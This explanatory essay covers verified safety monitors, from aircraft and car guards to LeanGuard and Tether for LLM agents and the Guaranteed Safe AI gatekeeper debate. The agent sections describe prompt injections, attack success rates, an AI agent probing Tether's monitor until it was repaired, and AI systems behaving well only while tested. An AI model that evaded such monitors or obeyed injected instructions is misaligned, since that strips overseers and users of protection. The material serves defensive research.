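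Cofer (2023) reports that colleagues also ran a verifier on a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum permitted distance. Verifying a network directly can thus reveal faults before flight, even when engineers plan to use a guard.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal safety rule for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims only to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, because no car can prevent every crash that others might cause.

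For a car following another, RSS requires a distance of at least

v_r·ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2B) − v_f²/(2F)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to A during its response time ρ, and then brakes at B or harder. F is the hardest the front car could brake. If the front vehicle is stationary, the last term disappears, leaving the same braking rule as for the car and the lorry.

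Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 3 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and F = 8 m/s². The required distance is 24 metres, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule that many drivers learn. If rain reduces the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² but the front car has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s², the required distance rises to 43 metres.

RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. Each rule specifies a proper response to a dangerous situation, such as braking at B or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules. The proof covers the rules, not the software in any car, and it depends on F being correct. If the front car crashes into a lorry, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it, so the required distance may be too short.

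Mobileye uses the RSS rules in its automated driving systems. Baidu announced in 2018 that it would add them to its Apollo driving platform, and Intel, Mobileye's parent company, released an open-source implementation. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that such safety models should include, but does not set their values. This adoption is good evidence that companies find the rules usable, but it does not show how many crashes the rules prevent.

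### An override that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic override called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing added it because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS was not a verified monitor, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

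In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its final report (2019) that an angle-of-attack sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high. The false reading triggered MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before losing control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault, but had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The following March, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people.

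A proof that the software followed its specification would not have prevented these crashes, because the specification allowed MCAS to act on one sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required Boeing to make the software compare both sensors before the aircraft could fly again in November 2020. MCAS now switches off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never so strongly that pilots can't counter it with the control column.

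Auto GCAS and the revised MCAS can both switch themselves off when they detect a fault, because a trained pilot is still flying the aircraft. A guard around an unverified neural network can't safely do this, because switching off would leave the network in sole control. The guard needs either enough independent sensors to keep working after a fault or a way to bring the plant to safety without them.

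### Emergency braking that waited

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

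The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the human operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash by then, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

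The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour. If the brakes had immediately slowed it at 7 m/s², the maximum deceleration Uber's software allowed, it would still have hit the pedestrian, but at roughly 15 miles per hour instead of 39.

Volvo had built its own emergency braking system into the car, but Uber disabled it whenever the software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's simulations, but they suggest that an ordinary, tested system could have made a large difference.

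The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had added the delay because of concerns about false alarms, but it used up the time in which braking would have helped. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's system switched on during tests. Auto GCAS's designers had also worried about false alarms, but they measured when a takeover would bother pilots and set the timing so that a recovery was still possible.

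### What certification accepts

Civil aviation's software guideline, DO-178C, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing unintended. They do this by tracing the code to requirements and checking which parts of it the tests run. Cofer explains that they can't trace a neural network's code this way.

The standards organisation ASTM published F3269 in 2017 to offer another route for drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. It describes how to surround a complex function with monitors and fallback controllers that engineers can assure by conventional means. According to Cofer, the hope was that the FAA would accept these safeguards as enough to let developers change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. F3269 does not itself amount to FAA approval, which depends on the particular aircraft and its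 use.

In conventional practice, a guard can reduce the demands on the controller, but only to a degree. SAE's guideline ARP4754 assigns development levels from A, the strictest, to E. If a catastrophe can occur only when two independent parts both fail, one can be developed to level A and the other to a lower level, but generally no lower than C. Level C still requires developers to trace software to its requirements, which they can't do for a neural network. A level A guard therefore does not automatically make a neural network acceptable as the controller.

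Under the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an applicant can use an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, when the applicant can only partly meet the objectives for explaining the network and assuring its training. The extra layer cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment of the system as a whole. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with public consultation running into February 2026.

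The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with lower-risk uses and treating neural networks that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning in operation. It is a plan for developing approval methods and does not include a general rule for how much a safety monitor counts toward approval.

Some of this caution comes from how rarely a guard would be allowed to fail. Suppose a network without a guard would cause a catastrophe once in every 1,000 flight hours. To meet the target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the guard can fail in at most one emergency in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million recoveries without a failure, compared with 1,670 for Auto GCAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes it is designed for.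 That greatly benefits a skilled pilot who rarely needs it, but the same success rate with this network would still allow a catastrophe every 50,000 hours.

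## Verified monitors for AI agents that act through software

An AI agent that handles customer service for an online shop is a language model that acts by writing tool calls. These are structured requests, such as "refund this order to this card", that an ordinary program carries out. The language model is the unverified controller, and the shop's database is the plant. A monitor can check each tool call before it runs. This is easier in one respect than monitoring a car, because the monitor can look up an order's exact status instead of estimating a distance from a noisy sensor. The fallback is usually to refuse the call, which leaves the database unchanged.

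Such agents need checking because they sometimes misapply the shop's rules and because outsiders can manipulate them. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the agent instructions that its owner would not want it to follow, either directly in the conversation or indirectly in material the agent reads. Training a model to ignore such instructions helps but does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

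### Policy languages for agents

The monitor needs a policy, a list of rules in a language precise enough for a program to apply. Amazon's Cedar is one such language, with rules that specify who may do what to which resource. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cedar evaluates each request separately. That is enough to enforce "agents may not delete accounts" but not "refund an order at most once". Dogwood, which Amazon introduced in August 2026, adds rules about the history of an agent's tool calls. Strands Box, which followed in October, applies Dogwood to the agent's commands and network traffic. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts which files an agent can reach and which network addresses it can contact.

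Cedar and OpenShell include formal checks on what a policy allows, but these checks cover only one action at a time. Sistla and colleagues, who built a competing system at Google DeepMind, say that none of the four supports proofs about whole sequences of actions.

### How LeanGuard decides

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) present *LEANGUARD*, a monitor whose policies and checker are both programs in the theorem prover Lean. Suppose the agent tries to exchange an item for a customer. LeanGuard first gathers trusted evidence, which consists of a snapshot of the database and its own log of earlier events. Nothing the agent writes or reads counts as evidence, so LeanGuard ignores an email claiming that the customer has agreed. If the policy requires consent, the customer must confirm through a separate trusted channel. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

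A policy contains permits (p), requirements (r) and forbids (f). LeanGuard allows a call exactly when the rules that apply to it satisfy

(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

LeanGuard allows a tool call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds (such as "this customer owns the order"), and no forbid holds. It therefore refuses any tool that no permit covers.

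The last condition makes the evaluation fail-closed, so missing information leads to a refusal. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order has not already had one, and the order's record lacks the field for past refunds. LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error and refuses the refund, whereas a carelessly written program might take it to mean "no refund yet" and pay twice.

Rules can also require that something happened at the previous step, that it happened at least once in the past, or that a condition has held since some event. The policy's author can limit each of these requirements to a time window or to events about the same order. LeanGuard logs a permitted call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a refund that is allowed only once, even if the reply to the first call gets lost.

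Sankar and colleagues proved that the checker applies these rules correctly. They defined what the rules mean separately from the checker's code, using a Lean library for temporal logic. They then proved that every call the checker allows satisfies that definition, for every policy and every history. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so proof checking doesn't delay the running agent.

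The theorem rules out bugs in the checker but not mistakes in the policy. It also assumes that the evidence matches the real database and that no consequential call bypasses the monitor, as Anderson required of a reference monitor in 1972. For the experiments, a language model drafted policies from the written rules of three simulated businesses, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. The corrected policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, which one person can read in full.

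### What LeanGuard prevented and what it cost

The researchers first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers. Five models from the Qwen family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that violated the policy and changed the database. With LeanGuard they made none. This follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it has allowed. The result therefore shows that the implementation worked, not that the policy was good.

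Without a guard, the agents completed 72.7% of ordinary tasks. They completed 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it explained which rule the call had broken and how to satisfy it. The difference between 70.9% and the unguarded rate could be due to chance. Completion fell most on the shop tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations.

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. The researchers covered seven of its 14 fields, including finance, medicine and law:

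| Outcome on DTap | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect prompt injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Benign tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The agents completed far fewer benign tasks because, in this test, LeanGuard let them read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. Tasks that needed a booking or a trade therefore failed, as did attacks that needed one. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the agents completed about 75% with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

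The agent in DTap is read-only, so the test does not measure how well LeanGuard distinguishes legitimate changes from malicious ones. τ²-bench allows changes but contains no attackers. Neither test covers the case most businesses would care about, in which an agent has permission to issue refunds and someone is trying to misuse it.

Sankar and colleagues also tried correcting refused calls, as a barrier filter corrects a car's acceleration. A program searches for a similar call and proves in Lean that the policy allows it. In recorded runs, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections during the runs, so the effect on task success is unknown.

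### Following data through a computer

LeanGuard can check a refund because the refund tool's effect is known in advance. A programming agent mostly runs shell commands, and one command can run a program that reads, changes or sends almost anything. LeanGuard blocks calls whose effect it can't determine, and on DTap almost half of those blocked calls were general shell commands.

Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, runs a command in a disposable copy of the computer's files to determine its effects. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy. Tether then either makes the changes permanent or throws the copy away. It also holds back each outgoing network request until the monitor has approved it.

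The policy uses labels that follow the data. Suppose a company's inventory is labeled "sensitive" and a status report is labeled "public". The agent may upload the report. If it later copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive too, and Tether blocks the upload even though the command is the same. The label persists through any number of intermediate copies. When Tether can't tell whether a program used a file's contents, it treats them as used, which is the same kind of over-approximation that reachability tools use for physical motion.

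Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants in Lean for a policy of 24 rules. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. The proofs cover sequences of any length made up of Tether's 11 kinds of action, but they don't cover the translation from real commands into those actions. They tested the translation with randomly generated commands and with an AI agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts at first and in none after two rounds of repairs.

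They then replayed recorded runs of programming agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 attacks that were in scope. It also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on the first benchmark and 5.0% on the second. For comparison, they ran Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews each command. These are the results for both benchmarks together:

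| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

"In scope" covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can model, which excludes background processes and database queries. Tether can refuse all of these, but it would then stop legitimate ones too. "In scope" also excludes attacks in which every action is permissible and the harm lies in the content, such as bad code in a file that the agent is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena can be judged only by something that understands the content, which Auto Mode can at least attempt to do.

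The false-positive rates may also be underestimates, because the researchers revised the policy after trying it on runs from the same benchmarks. Even at these rates, most alarms in ordinary use would be false. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor that blocked 4.7% of harmless runs would block about 47 of them for every attack.

### Where the comparison with a car breaks down

A car's monitor has to look ahead because the car keeps moving. If a plant stays as it is when the controller does nothing, every state in which nothing bad has happened is recoverable, and the monitor needs to check only the next action. LeanGuard and Tether both rely on this. Unlike a shield, neither calculates a recoverable set or looks for dead ends.

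Some software plants change even when the agent does nothing. In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent has to keep a database's disks from filling up and finds a backup disk 95% full. If a monitor refuses every deletion, the disk may fill and the backups may stop. For such a plant, engineers need a fallback other than refusal, perhaps one that adds storage or calls an operator.

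Refusal can also leave a job half done. Suppose a command places an order with a supplier and then tries to change a protected file. Tether could let the order go out, because the command had not yet done anything wrong, and then discard all the command's file changes, including the record of the order. In the medical part of DTap, LeanGuard refused to register patients, and most later calls failed because the patients had not been registered. In a real clinic, that refusal could delay treatment.

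An agent can also cause harm through what it says. LeanGuard checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the customer. In customer-service and travel attacks where the reply alone caused the harm, it reduced the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%. In all 289 attacks that succeeded against LeanGuard on DTap, the agent changed no database but caused harm in other ways, for example by misstating a bill or giving a manipulated diagnosis.

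Checking the replies would require a definition of a harmful reply, which nobody can write in Lean. The same problem affects actions. In He and Yu's example, the agent misunderstands a folder's name and deletes the database's only usable backups. The command is well formed, and the agent has permission to delete old files. A rule such as "always keep one backup that can restore the database" would have prevented this, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

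He and Yu have a panel of different language models vote on each proposed change instead. In 500 test scenarios, this reduced the approval of unsafe changes from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3%, and typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds. The panel's decisions are not proven correct, and models with similar training can make the same mistake. But the panel can reject a change because of a harm that no rule covers, so it could be a useful second check behind a formal policy.

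### A gatekeeper that predicts consequences

LeanGuard's rules specify which calls an agent may make, but they don't predict the effects of those calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an AI system's actions by their effects, including physical ones. In the proposed approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

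One version of this is a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the world. The AI system has to submit a proof with every plan, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through only if the proof is valid. Because it only checks proofs, the gatekeeper can stay small however capable the AI system becomes. Where a proof is not feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computing time.

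Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, before engineers had a better theory of why bridges stood up, about a quarter of them collapsed within a decade. But bridge builders still rely on safety margins and inspections, so the comparison supports better models more than it supports proof.

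The proposal also has the problem of undefined harm, on a larger scale. A specification such as "never do anything that may plausibly harm a human" needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm separately for each use.

### Objections and replies

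Andrew Dickson argued in an essay that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for a proof to rule out the most serious AI risks. One of Dickson's examples was a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole human body, which is far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the requirements for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

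Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be vague and still safe to use, as long as it never excludes something that can really happen. For example, to show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells, and refuse to make the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies and that the whole scheme is too hard at present.

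Loose models are a sound idea, and tools for hybrid systems depend on them. But a model can become so loose that the gatekeeper forbids nearly every action, as happens when an enclosure of a car's possible positions grows to cover the whole road. Whether the gatekeeper is practical depends on how often this happens, and the only way to find out is to build one for a realistic problem.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much easier to verify because the proof doesn't involve biology. But the board would have to make the hardest judgement, and be right about every sequence on its list.

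Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the same post, objected that anyone who believed in a guarantee would see no point in monitoring the system while it runs. This is not a strong objection, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. A monitor can check that condition, as ModelPlex does for cars and water tanks. Ammann proposes switching to a backup controller when observations stop matching the model.

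Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope is more serious. Supporters of the gatekeeper cite well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but the dangers of general-purpose AI when arguing that it is necessary. Ammann partly agrees, and thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety. The gatekeeper could therefore protect a power grid from an AI system that manages it, but not the customers who talk to the shop's agent.

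Dickson also doubted that AI would help soon enough, since building models and specifications is harder than finding proofs. Specifications did take most of the effort in verifying Signal's encryption library. But people managed to write them, whereas no one has written comparable specifications for a virus or a conversation.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of the gatekeeper idea was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It aimed to show that AI could manage physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped that success would lead to a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

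In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a funding round for a team to train specialised AI for the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that general models had improved faster than expected, so they would probably gain the necessary skills without ARIA's money. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the team to its open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware.

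ARIA later also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects continued. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress had disproved this. A gatekeeper restrains only the people who choose to use one, so it offers much less protection if anyone can get a similar model without it.

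Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI's growing skill at attacking computers makes verified software more urgent. Physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup remain a later goal. The plan also lists a problem that Dickson had raised, how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in use.

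ARIA's reasons concern timing and politics, which are not evidence that a gatekeeper can't work. But the change postpones the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for after calling the proposal "vaporware". ARIA will probably produce verified security software first. Hatfield-Dodds supports that too, but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.
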